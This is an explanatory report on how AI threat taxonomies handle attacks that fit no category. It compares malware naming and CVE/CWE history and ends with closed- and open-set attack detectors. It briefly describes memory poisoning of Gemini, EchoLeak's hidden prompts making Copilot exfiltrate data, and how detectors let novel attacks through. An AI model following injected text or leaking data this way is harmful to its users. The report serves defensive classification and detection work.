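# What happens to attacks that fall outside a fixed AI threat taxonomy

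## What is a threat taxonomy, and when is it closed?

A threat taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting attacks, weaknesses or incidents. Security teams use taxonomies to keep statistics, label the data that trains their detectors, and talk with other organisations in shared terms. The best-known taxonomies for AI systems are only a few years old, and some attacks appear before any taxonomy has a category for them.

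One such attack planted text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant, where it kept influencing the assistant's behaviour long after the original conversation. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, had a top-ten list for language-model applications at the time, but it had no entry for poisoned memory. OWASP added one in December 2025 in a second list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which gives the Gemini attack as its example.

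An attack is *unlisted* if no category of the taxonomy in use describes it at the time it occurs. The time between an attack's first public demonstration and its first entry in a given taxonomy is the *listing lag*. How people classify the attack during that time depends largely on whether the taxonomy is a *closed list*, meaning that its users must pick from the categories given and cannot add one until the next edition. Some lists offer a *residual category*, such as "other" or "unknown", for attacks that fit none of the named categories. Without one, people tend to choose the closest named category, and a category that collects many different attacks because no other fits them becomes a *catch-all category*. An analyst could have filed the Gemini attack under prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. That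 label would have recorded how the text got in but omitted the fact that it stayed.

### What the categories sort

Taxonomies differ in what they sort, which causes a good deal of confusion. An attack is something a person does to a system. A weakness is a general kind of flaw, such as a failure to check input, and a vulnerability is a flaw of that kind in a particular product. For ordinary software, the CWE catalogue covers weaknesses and the CVE catalogue covers vulnerabilities. A harm is the damage that follows, and an incident is the whole episode as it happened to someone.

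*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) nests most of these inside one another. The innermost is an event, which is an action directed at a target. An attack adds the tool, the vulnerability and the unauthorised result. An incident adds the attackers and their objectives. One incident can contain many attacks, so the number of incidents and the number of attacks in the same month can differ.

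OWASP's list for language-model applications mixes attacks, weaknesses and outcomes. Prompt Injection is an attack. Excessive Agency is a weakness in which the application gives the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Misinformation is an outcome, a false output that a person or downstream system treats as true, and it requires no attacker. If injected text leads an assistant with excessive permissions to delete files, an analyst can file the case under Prompt Injection or Excessive Agency, and the list has no rule for choosing between them.

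Other taxonomies classify attacks by the attacker's goal. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, index prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because the technique can serve all four goals. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for attacks on language models. They found that the main standards each use a different criterion to classify attacks and share little beyond the distinction between direct injection, which a user types, and indirect injection, which arrives in a document, web page or tool output. A category in one taxonomy may therefore have no equivalent in another.

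### The lists that recur

**OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.** The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a volunteer community, maintains this ranking of the most critical risks to applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. It covers the model as a component inside an application, but not as an actor that calls tools, keeps memory between sessions and has its own downstream effects.

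**OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications.** The same project wrote this companion list for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act across several steps. More than 100 contributors worked on it (OWASP, 2025). Its ten entries run from Agent Goal Hijack to Rogue Agents. It leaves the simpler risks of models that only produce text to the older list.

**MITRE ATT&CK** is a catalogue of intruders' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they try to achieve it). MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the catalogue, which covers company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. It has mostly not covered attacks on AI models, although MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in the October 2026 release.

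**MITRE ATLAS** is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI-enabled systems, and complements ATT&CK without repeating all of it. MITRE (2023) built it from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams (teams that attack a system to test it). It therefore excludes techniques that nobody has yet used or shown to work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes **NIST AI 100-2**, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues cited above. It classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so it has no category for an event that OWASP would file under Misinformation.

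If "closed" means that the maintainers consider a taxonomy finished, none of the five is closed. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy and terminology are not meant to be exhaustive. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS moved to monthly releases and added a workflow for outsiders to propose techniques. A top-ten list omits lower-ranked risks by design.

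A taxonomy becomes closed when an organisation copies its category names into a drop-down menu, a database field or the output layer of a classifier. The person or program doing the sorting then has a fixed set of answers, even if the original document describes the taxonomy as open. Monthly releases shorten the wait for a new category, but an analyst who has to label an alert today must still choose from the existing ones.

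### Exhaustive and exclusive

Security researchers had a standard for taxonomies before any of these lists existed. Howard and Longstaff, adapting earlier work by Edward Amoroso, ask for six properties. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no case fits more than one, and exhaustive, so that every possible case fits somewhere. They should also be unambiguous, repeatable (the same case gets the same label whoever sorts it), accepted and useful. These requirements were meant for practical use. In *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998), Howard describes a taxonomy he used to classify 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to the CERT Coordination Center, the early internet's emergency response organisation.

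Plain lists of attack names do badly by this standard. Howard and Longstaff take a list of 24 terms, including viruses and logic bombs, and point out that a virus may contain a logic bomb, so the categories overlap. Better definitions would not fix this, because real attackers combine methods, and a combined attack belongs in several categories even if the categories themselves don't overlap. Adding terms until the list is complete would not work either, because the list would become too long to apply, and the number of things that can go wrong with an information system may have no limit.

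Despite these problems, the two authors do not give up on taxonomies. They call a taxonomy an approximation and expect even a satisfactory one to fall short somewhere. Some schemes in use openly drop the requirement that categories be mutually exclusive. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for incident response teams, allows an incident to have several classifications. It advises teams to stick to the main categories because finer ones would cause confusion between organisations.

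Any taxonomy can be made exhaustive by adding an "other" category. Suppose a team sorts 100 incidents into prompt injection, data poisoning, supply chain and "other", and counts 60, 10, 5 and 25. Every incident has a place, but the scheme would be just as exhaustive with only prompt injection and "other", since every incident either is prompt injection or is not. The team can't tell from the count whether the 25 are one new attack that struck 25 times, which calls for an urgent fix, or 25 unrelated oddities, which may call for nothing. Nobody can write a detection rule or assign a repair team knowing only that an incident doesn't fit the named categories. Howard and Longstaff treated the several "other" boxes in a well-known taxonomy of software flaws as a sign that its list of flaws might be incomplete.

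Very broad categories also make a taxonomy exhaustive, with a similar drawback. Nearly any attack on a computer corrupts information, leaks it or denies someone a service, so a team that uses those three categories will seldom find an attack that doesn't fit, but it will learn little from classifying attacks this way.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications favours broad entries. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, the editors added instructions hidden in images and audio to the existing Prompt Injection entry, and the use of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to remove safety behaviour to Data and Model Poisoning. They reasoned that thin new categories would fragment the list for no gain. This is a fair argument for a document meant to raise awareness, but it works less well for telling attacks apart. Damianakis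 and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and sort such attacks by six mechanisms, nearly all of which OWASP's list would label Prompt Injection.

### Four ways to fall outside

An attack can fall outside a taxonomy because no category exists for it. For example, language-model applications often store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them. OWASP's 2023 list had no entry for weaknesses of this kind. An analyst could file the attack under sensitive information disclosure, but that would record only the result, not the method. New attacks often cause familiar kinds of damage, and classifying them by that damage hides how they work.

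**The attack spans several categories.** The EchoLeak attack used hidden prompts to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without a click from the user. Under OWASP's list for language-model applications, this counts as both prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. Both labels are correct, but neither describes the full sequence of steps. If a form accepts only one label, two analysts may well choose differently, and the classification then lacks the repeatability that Howard and Longstaff asked for. Damianakis and Psounis found that injection attacks usually combine several techniques, so this kind of overlap is normal.

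An attack can fall outside a taxonomy because a category is worded too narrowly. The 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10 had an entry called System Prompt Leakage, which refers to the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An attacker may instead extract descriptions of the tools that the model can call, or policy text that the application has fetched for it. These are leaks of the same kind, but the entry's name did not cover them. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the editors renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to include such material.

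Narrow wording can also be deliberate. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as prompt injection only if it overrides the instructions of an application or a user, so a jailbreak sent to a bare model with no such instructions falls outside their taxonomy. An image with subtly altered pixels that carry no readable instruction also falls outside it. Both exclusions are reasonable, but a team that used the taxonomy as its only list would have no category for either attack.

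**An attack can fall between the scopes of two lists.** OWASP divides its two lists at the point where a model stops being a component and becomes an actor, and Respan observes that many real incidents sit on that line. For example, a customer-service assistant might keep notes from one session to the next but be unable to call tools. Its memory suggests the agentic list, but its lack of tools suggests the other. OWASP advises reading both, which works for a person who has time. A ticketing system that routes each case to one of two teams has to pick one, and each team can reasonably think the case belongs to the other. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io proposes sorting each AI component by whether it calls tools, whether it carries state between sessions, and what it can write to, instead of choosing between the lists.

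### From the list to the forms

This matters because taxonomies are used outside the documents that define them, and were always meant to be. In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (1997), Lindqvist and Jonsson intended their taxonomy for incident reporting, statistics, warning bulletins and intrusion detection systems. The AI lists have spread in much the same way.

Official threat lists can influence the data used to train attack detectors. Developers label examples of malicious text and train a model to reproduce the labels. A model that must assign every input to one of its training classes is a closed-set classifier, and it has no class for an attack that the labels left out. The official lists do not strictly determine these labels. None of the more than twenty public prompt-injection datasets that Damianakis and Psounis surveyed used a standardised set of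 categories, and some recorded only whether a text was an attack. Commercial tools can apply the official lists to data directly. Respan's product attaches OWASP and ATLAS identifiers to each successful test attack, then turns the finding into a dataset row and an automatic check on live traffic.

Alerts get their tags from detection rules. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK contains 703 detection strategies and 1,770 more specific analytics for company networks alone, and a rule built from one of them can tag every alert it raises with the identifier of the matching technique. Managers then measure *technique coverage*, the share of a taxonomy's techniques for which the organisation has at least one detection rule. This measure leaves out unlisted attacks entirely, so coverage can be 100 percent even when such an attack goes undetected.

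Response plans use the same categories. OWASP's guide pairs its risks with mitigations, and a team that writes one plan per entry will have no plan for an attack outside the list. The categories also reach people who never chose them, because products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to OWASP's taxonomy of agentic threats or embed it, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues.

Threat taxonomies end up in the forms people fill out. MITRE offers ATLAS for reporting attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's documents appear in procurement questionnaires and audit findings even though they have no legal force. Choosing an OWASP label can also determine the labels used in other frameworks, because an appendix to the 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine of them, according to Invicti.

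Reported incidents can then shape the next list. For its 2026 ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The classified incidents received a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote of practitioners received the rest. The 1,075 unclassified incidents, about 14 percent of the total, had no influence on the order. An unlisted attack classified under the nearest entry would have counted as evidence for that entry.

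## What happened to malware and software flaws that fitted no category?

Antivirus researchers agreed on a convention for naming viruses in 1991, and security teams have catalogued software flaws under a common scheme since 1999. Both groups kept finding examples that fitted no existing category. Antivirus companies were free to invent new categories, and they ended up with tens of thousands of names and a large number of unnamed files. Security teams gave each software flaw an identifier first and left its type for later.

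### The 1991 convention for naming viruses

Early antivirus products often had different names for the same virus. To reduce the confusion, the Computer Anti-virus Researchers Organization (CARO), an informal group of specialists, set up a committee of Fridrik Skulason, Alan Solomon and Vesselin Bontchev. Under the convention CARO adopted, a full name has up to four parts, Family.Group.Major_Variant.Minor_Variant, plus an optional modifier. The family is the main unit and contains viruses whose code has a similar structure. The committee conceded that nobody could define a family formally.

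In a paper for a 2005 conference, Bontchev gives a working test for whether two programs, X and Y, belong to the same family. A researcher counts how many short stretches of code in X (12 to 16 bytes long) also occur in Y, then divides that count by the number of such stretches in Y. The researcher repeats the calculation in the other direction and averages the two results. An average above roughly 0.5 or 0.6 puts the programs in one family, while unrelated programs usually score 0.05 or less. If a new virus resembles nothing known, the researcher starts a new family. Researchers could therefore add to the list as needed, which a drop-down menu copied from one of today's AI lists doesn't allow.

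Finding a good new name still took effort, and the committee did not think every virus deserved one, so it created several residual categories for the uninteresting ones. "Trivial" covers overwriting viruses with 100 bytes of code or less, and "HLLO" covers overwriting viruses written in a high-level programming language. A group of names beginning with "Silly" covers small viruses that do nothing except replicate. Bontchev calls these categories artificial families because their members share a few properties but not their code. The names still carry some information. For example, "SillyCE" means that a virus is short, does not stay in memory, and infects both COM and EXE files.

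The convention allowed a temporary name for a virus that nobody had analysed yet, such as _1234, where the number is how many bytes the virus adds to a file. It required a proper name as soon as possible. If a scanner recognised a family but could not tell its variants apart, the convention required it to report only the family.

Confusion continued under the convention, partly because it set the form of a name but not which virus got which name. Two scanners could report the same worm as Win32/MyDoom.BQ and Win32/MyDoom.ED, and both names would follow the convention. The committee settled such cases while there were fewer than about 10,000 known malicious programs. By the time of Bontchev's paper, the total was approaching 250,000, and often more than 5,000 new ones appeared in a month. Laboratory staff could quickly add detection for a new file but usually lacked the training to classify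 it. Correcting a bad name was also expensive once it had appeared in press releases and printed documentation.

CARO could not make anyone comply. One of the three committee members recalls in Virus Bulletin's *CARO* (2017) that companies did not always support their employees' participation, and that marketing departments seemed to dislike the idea of technical staff drinking beer with competitors. According to G DATA's *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019), most vendors adopted name components like those CARO had suggested, but often used their own terms and order.

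Bontchev tells of a user whose scanners reported five viruses on her machine: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. When she removed one, the other four disappeared, because all five names belonged to the same virus. Newer malware has the same problem. G DATA's *Malware family naming hell is our own fault* (2021) lists a dozen names for the malware best known as NotPetya, and adds that no institution keeps a complete list of malware names and their definitions.

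### Labels that look like families

As the volume of malware grew, antivirus products came to rely on generic and heuristic detections, which respond to traits or behaviour that many unrelated programs share. These detections can catch a file that no person has examined, but they can't identify its family. The file instead gets a label like Trojan.Generic followed by a serial code, as *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders* (2022) explains. Vendors had little reason to be more precise, since classifying malware matters less to them than detecting it, as Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues point out in *AVCLASS* (2016).

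Trojan.Generic is obviously a residual category, but some other residual labels look like the names of malware families. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) lists Razy, WisdomEyes and Artemis as placeholders that Bitdefender, Baidu and McAfee use when they have nothing more specific. A program that counts families will count these too unless it is set to exclude them.

*Beyond Labeling* (2019) examined 29 files that a set of pattern-matching rules had identified as one variant of Zeus, a banking trojan. When the researchers combined the antivirus labels for the same files, 25 fell under seven other names and 4 had no family name. The most common name, on ten of the files, was Razy, a placeholder. If the rules were right, about a third of the files had been given a placeholder name even though their family already had a name and a rule existed that could recognise it.

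### How far the labels disagree

Maggi, Bellini and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies*, studied the labels that four antivirus vendors gave to 98,798 malware samples. The researchers counted two vendors as agreeing if they grouped the same files together, even if one wrote "backdoor" where the other wrote "trojan". They split each label into type, family, platform and version, and used these parts to arrange each vendor's files into nested groups.

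They then measured how differently two vendors grouped files. The distance between two groups was 1 minus the fraction of their combined files that appeared in both. For each of one vendor's groups, they found the distance to the other vendor's closest group, then averaged these distances. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the two results. A distance of 0 means the vendors grouped the files identically.

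Suppose there are three files. Vendor A puts all three in one group, while vendor B puts files 1 and 2 together and keeps file 3 separate. The distance is 0.42, but the disagreement is mild because B has only divided A's group more finely. Maggi and colleagues call this weak inconsistency. If A instead groups file 1 with file 2, and B groups file 2 with file 3, the distance is only slightly higher, at 0.5, yet neither vendor's names could be translated into the other's. The researchers looked for this strong inconsistency separately because the distance alone may not reveal it. They found it in the real labels, including large groups of samples that they saw no sensible way to reconcile. Some vendors were also much more consistent than others.

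Taking a vote among the engines helps only partly. Sebastián and colleagues built AVClass, a tool that strips generic words out of the labels, merges known aliases and picks the family name with the most votes. It doesn't require a majority because more than half of the engines seldom agree. Joyce and colleagues later tested their own tool, ClarAVy, on 3,095 malicious Windows files whose true families were known from published reports. ClarAVy named the right family for 64 percent of the files, against 54 percent for AVClass at its best. For 18.64 percent of the files, no engine's label contained the true family, so no voting method could have recovered it. For a further 11.53 percent, only one engine's label did.

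### How many files have no family

van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, counted on a much larger scale. VirusTotal is a service that runs submitted files through up to 70 antivirus engines, and the researchers collected its reports on 235.7 million files from December 2020 to December 2021. AVClass's successor found a family name for 64.3 percent of them. Among files that were new to VirusTotal, it could name 62 percent on first sight and left 38 percent without a name.

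These figures somewhat overstate the number of unnamed malicious files, because in the last month of the study the researchers also collected files that no engine had flagged, and many of those were harmless. A rough calculation from the monthly volumes suggests that the unnamed share would be nearer 30 percent without the unflagged files.

Even the files that did get a name were poorly sorted. The tool produced 74,360 family names, 56 percent of which applied to only one file each. Many were codes for individual signatures that the tool had mistaken for names, and the researchers estimated the real number of families at about 33,800. An open list had removed any shortage of categories, but the people who could decide where a file belonged still had too little time to do so.

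Some files get a family name later. Van Liebergen and colleagues report that the share of files with a family tends to rise with age, and that the same tool could name 97.8 percent of the files in a collection from 2012 and 98.9 percent in one from 2016. But both are reference collections of malware with known families, so these shares would be higher than in a raw stream of submissions regardless of the files' age.

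Re-examining a catch-all category can recover much of the detail it hides. When Joyce and colleagues tested ClarAVy on a second collection, they found 47 files that it had wrongly labelled NukeSped, a remote access tool used by the North Korean group Lazarus. The files came from 33 other families, all linked to North Korean groups. Vendors had apparently been using NukeSped for any North Korean malware they couldn't place. The label was good enough for guessing who was behind an attack, but anyone who counted files by label would have counted those 33 families as NukeSped.

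Files can also be sorted without names. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped all their files by simple features, such as a structural fingerprint that VirusTotal computes. One full run took 15 hours. In 29,000 groups, several engines had flagged most of the files. Those groups also held 190,000 files that no engine had flagged. The researchers inferred from the other files in their groups that these were probably malware too, but did not analyse each one.

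### Why CVE began without types

Software flaws had a similar naming problem in the 1990s. MITRE wanted to combine the output of the various security tools on its own network, but each tool had its own list of flaws. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, that let intruders get at files by guessing their NFS identifiers. One database called the flaw nfs-guess, a scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it together with other flaws under a third title. It was also unclear how many NFS flaws there were. The scanner had 13 checks for them, and searches of two databases returned 20 and 4.

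Other researchers were trying to build a proper taxonomy. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted one that would give each flaw a unique place, as biology does for animals, and help designers anticipate flaws in their systems. Mann and Christey supported this work but did not want to wait for it. They compared the situation to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787 but Mendeleev's periodic table did not appear until 1869. For more than 80 years, chemists could discuss the elements without agreeing on how to arrange them.

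Mann and Christey's proposal became CVE, now short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An entry needed only a unique name and enough description to tell the flaw apart from the others. They left out the type of flaw. They even left out the affected operating system, because they had tried to record it and found how hard it would be to agree on the level of detail. Each further field would give people something else to disagree about. Tool makers could keep any other information in their own databases and link it to the CVE name.

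A shared list also saves work. Connecting n databases directly means maintaining n(n−1)/2 mappings, one for every pair, while connecting each database to a shared list takes only n. For ten databases, that is 10 mappings instead of 45. However, translating between databases through the shared list can lose precision, because their entries rarely correspond one to one.

Even a flat list needs a rule for what counts as one flaw. Mann and Christey wanted entries more specific than "buffer overflow" but more general than each fault in each piece of software, largely because existing tools already worked at that level.

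MITRE published the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list in September 1999, and security companies immediately announced compatible products, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Aylward's *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (1999) quotes a complaint from Ted Doty that CVE had no structure for browsing. Doty's users liked to ask for lists such as all the high-risk FTP checks that might affect Solaris, and CVE could not help them. Aylward described CVE as a concordance, like a book he owned that cross-references the words in different versions of the Bible. Shostack (1999) gladly adopted the description in the same mailing-list thread.

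The antivirus industry tried something similar with the Common Malware Enumeration, which assigned one identifier to a threat whatever each vendor called it. It was defunct by 2010, when WeLiveSecurity's *Malware classification and the lovely bones* mentioned it. Maggi and colleagues say the approach proved unfeasible. This was probably because nobody could say where one threat ended and the next began. Malware authors use kits and steal code from one another, so one file may derive from several earlier programs. A software flaw is easier to define, because it belongs to a particular product, whose maker can fix it. Bontchev's version of the CARO scheme recommends using CVE names as the family names for programs that exploit a known flaw.

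### CWE and the two placeholders

The types come from a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *CWE VIEW* describes it as a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities. CWE arranges its entries in a hierarchy from broad types to narrow ones, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command.

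The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds information to CVE entries, including a CWE type. According to NIST's *NVD CWE Slice*, its analysts use only a subset of CWE, about 130 types. The subset deliberately includes types from different levels of the hierarchy, because some CVE entries contain much more detail than others. An analyst who can see that outside input reaches a command, but not what sort of command it is, can choose the general type for injection, CWE-74, instead of a more specific one such as SQL injection, CWE-89. CARO's rule about reporting only the family worked in the same way. A broad type gives a reader more information than "other" would.

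NIST also has two placeholders for records that get no type from the subset. NVD-CWE-Other is for flaws whose type lies outside the subset, and NVD-CWE-noinfo is for flaws that can't be classified because the details are unknown or unspecified. Neither placeholder means that the flaw is of a new kind. A flaw labelled NVD-CWE-Other may have a suitable entry in the full CWE catalogue that is not among the 130 or so NIST uses.

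An old tally republished by Vulners, made when the database was much smaller, covered about 91,600 records. Of these, 26,304 (29 percent) were labelled NVD-CWE-Other and 6,490 (7 percent) were labelled NVD-CWE-noinfo, so more than a third had no usable type. These shares are poor evidence of how many new kinds of flaw were appearing, because NIST could reduce the first figure by adding types to its subset.

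In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record in its vulnerability database. ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (2026) attributes the change to a 263 percent rise in reported vulnerabilities, and says that NIST now analyses in depth only vulnerabilities that meet one of three criteria. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the rest stay in the database marked "Not Scheduled", and NIST will not automatically add severity scores or product data to them. Unanalysed records from before March 1, 2026 are also marked "Not Scheduled", except for flaws in an official catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

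NIST's analysts also assign types from the subset, so a "Not Scheduled" record will probably have a type only if the organisation that submitted it provided one. A record may now lack a usable type because an analyst found no match in the subset, because the analyst had too little information, or because no analyst has looked at it. Anyone looking for new kinds of flaw among the untyped records has to separate these cases before counting them.

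### When a missing type does no harm

CVE-2010-3315 is a flaw in Subversion, a program that tracks changes to source code. With a certain setting on, the server mishandled access rules for a named repository, so logged-in users could get past its restrictions. A copy of the record on Hugging Face, last updated in August 2024, almost 14 years after the flaw became public, has no CWE type or severity score.

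The gap made little difference to people who ran Subversion. The record lists the affected versions (1.5.x before 1.5.8 and 1.6.x before 1.6.13) and links to Subversion's own advisory, Debian's security tracker, and a definition that scanning tools can use to detect the flaw. An administrator could find and fix the problem with that information alone. The subset that NIST uses also has a type that seems to fit the flaw well, Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863), which covers software that checks permissions incorrectly.

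The missing type matters more to someone who counts flaws, for instance to decide what to teach developers or which testing tool to buy. A search for authorisation flaws by CWE type would miss this record. Omitting one record has little effect on the counts, but omitting a third of a database is enough to distort a ranking of flaw types, especially if some types go unlabelled more often than others.

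A scanner that blocks malware on arrival can prevent harm even if the malware belongs to no known family. Bontchev notes that antivirus developers came to see removal as secondary for this reason. *Unsupervised Detection and Clustering of Malicious TLS Flows* (2021) presents a system that looks for malicious encrypted traffic without using family names. Of the 972,000 malware samples in that study, 41 percent had only generic labels, and the system could still detect their traffic. It also shows an analyst other malicious samples that produce similar traffic, which the analyst can study even if none of them has a name.

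A family name becomes more useful once malware has infected a machine. CARO grouped viruses by their code partly because similar programs tend to need similar removal, and Sebastián and colleagues list choosing a disinfection method and finding the culprit among the uses of a family label. Someone cleaning up after Trojan.Generic knows that the machine had malware on it, but they can't learn from the label what the malware did or how to remove it. They can look up the file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The hash identifies the exact file, so work can begin, much as it can with a CVE name. But a slightly altered copy of the same malware will have a different hash.

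A team can sort the leftovers again later only if it has kept more than the label "other". Joyce and colleagues could separate the 33 families behind the NukeSped label because they had a collection with reliable family names to check against. Van Liebergen and colleagues could regroup millions of unnamed files because VirusTotal's reports included technical details of each one.

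## What does a detector do with an attack type it was never trained on?

A closed-set classifier must choose from a fixed set of labels, so it labels an unlisted attack as a known attack or as "benign". Analysts who sort malware or software flaws can leave an item without a type and come back to it later.

### From scores to a label

A closed-set classifier first turns an input into a list of numbers that describe it (its features). From the features it computes one score per class, and a higher score means a better match. It then converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a formula known as softmax, and outputs the class with the highest probability. For N classes with scores z_1 to z_N, the probability of class i is:

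p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N)]

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The known classes share all the probability, so none is left for an attack of any other type.

Suppose a detector for a language-model application has four classes, and an attack of a new kind gets these scores:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
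|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 2.1 | 8.17 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.26 |
| Data theft | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Benign | 2.3 | 9.97 | 0.38 |

The detector lets the attack through because benign is the most probable single class, at 38 percent, even though the three attack classes total 62 percent. A more detailed taxonomy can make this worse, because dividing the same 62 percent among ten attack classes would leave each one further behind benign. Comparing benign with the sum of the attack probabilities fixes this particular error, but the alert would still need a name, and the best one available would be "injection", at 31 percent.

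A yes-or-no detector avoids the split because it has only two classes, attack and benign. It can catch a new type of attack that shares enough features with old ones. But it is still a closed-set classifier, so it gives one of the two labels even to an input unlike either class, and an alert labeled only "attack" doesn't help anyone choose a response plan.

A multi-label detector computes a separate probability for each label, usually as 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the model's raw score for that label. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If an input gets 0.3 for injection, 0.2 for jailbreak and 0.1 for data theft, and the threshold is 0.5, the detector returns no label. This is less misleading than a wrong label, but the request still goes through if the surrounding software treats "no label" as "no attack".

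### High confidence in unfamiliar inputs

In the example, the winning class had a probability of only 0.38. A rule that sends anything below 0.5 to a person would have stopped the request. This is the simplest way to let a classifier abstain, and it works if unfamiliar inputs get low probabilities, but often they don't. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried such thresholds on image classifiers and found that they helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown inputs got probabilities low enough to be caught.

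Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If all four scores in the table fell by 10, the input would match every class far worse, yet the probabilities would stay the same. If the three attack scores fell by 3 and the benign score stayed at 2.3, the probability of benign would rise from 38 to 93 percent, even though the input matched benign no better than before. Bendale and Boult suspect that something like this happens with "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular to a person but which a network labels with high confidence. Whoever makes such an image can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others.

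A classifier can become more confident as inputs get further from its training examples. Many classifiers draw a boundary between classes and give everything on one side the same label, however far away it is. Suppose the scores in the table are simple weighted sums of the features, with no constant term. Multiplying every feature by ten then multiplies every score by ten, which raises the probability of benign from 0.38 to 0.87, even though the new input may be much further from any training example. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey, describes how a closed-set classifier divides the whole feature space among its known classes, so it always assigns an unknown input to one of them.

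Low confidence is a better sign of ambiguity than of novelty. An input that looks equally like injection and a jailbreak will get a low top probability even if both classes are well represented in the training data. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) draws this distinction for classifiers with a rejection option, which protect against confusion between known classes but still leave an unlimited region where an unknown input can get a known label.

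### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a model can classify an input as belonging to none of its known classes. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They observe that there is no good basis for assigning labels in the region far from the training data. They call this region open space and measure how much of it a classifier assigns to a given class.

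Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns input x to the class and 0 if it doesn't. Let O be the open space that gets the label, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and all the training examples of the class. The open space risk is then:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the labelled region that lies far from any training example. Suppose inputs have one feature that runs from −10 to 10, and all known injections fall between 0 and 1. A classifier that labels everything above 0 as injection covers a stretch of length 10, of which 9 is open space, so the risk is 0.9. Adding an upper boundary at 2 shortens the stretch to 2, of which 1 is open space, and the risk falls to 0.5.

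Moving the upper boundary down to 1 would reduce the risk to zero, but the classifier would then reject a slightly unusual injection at 1.1. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise a sum, R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, starts with an ordinary classifier that has one flat boundary and adds a second boundary parallel to it, much like the upper limit in the example. It then shifts both boundaries to balance the risk against the training error.

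They also measure how open a problem is, with the formula 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)), where the target classes are those the classifier has to identify. If a detector is trained to identify four classes and tested on those four plus four new ones, the openness is 18 percent. With 96 new ones, it is 72 percent. The formula is useful for comparing experiments, but it requires the number of testing classes, and nobody knows how many types of attack will appear next year.

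A developer might instead train an "other" class on miscellaneous inputs, which adds one more known class with its own examples and boundaries. Bendale and Boult point out that this works for things the developer already knows about and considers uninteresting, but that nobody can collect examples of everything unknown.

Their alternative, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step in a network that has already learned its classes:

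1. For each class, it takes the training examples that the network classified correctly and averages their scores across all the classes. The result is a typical pattern of scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, usually also gets fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales.
2. It measures how far the class's own examples lie from this average, and fits a statistical curve to the largest of those distances.
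3. For a new input, it uses the curve to estimate the probability that the input is an outlier for each of the top-scoring classes. It reduces those classes' scores accordingly and moves what it has taken away to a new class, "unknown".

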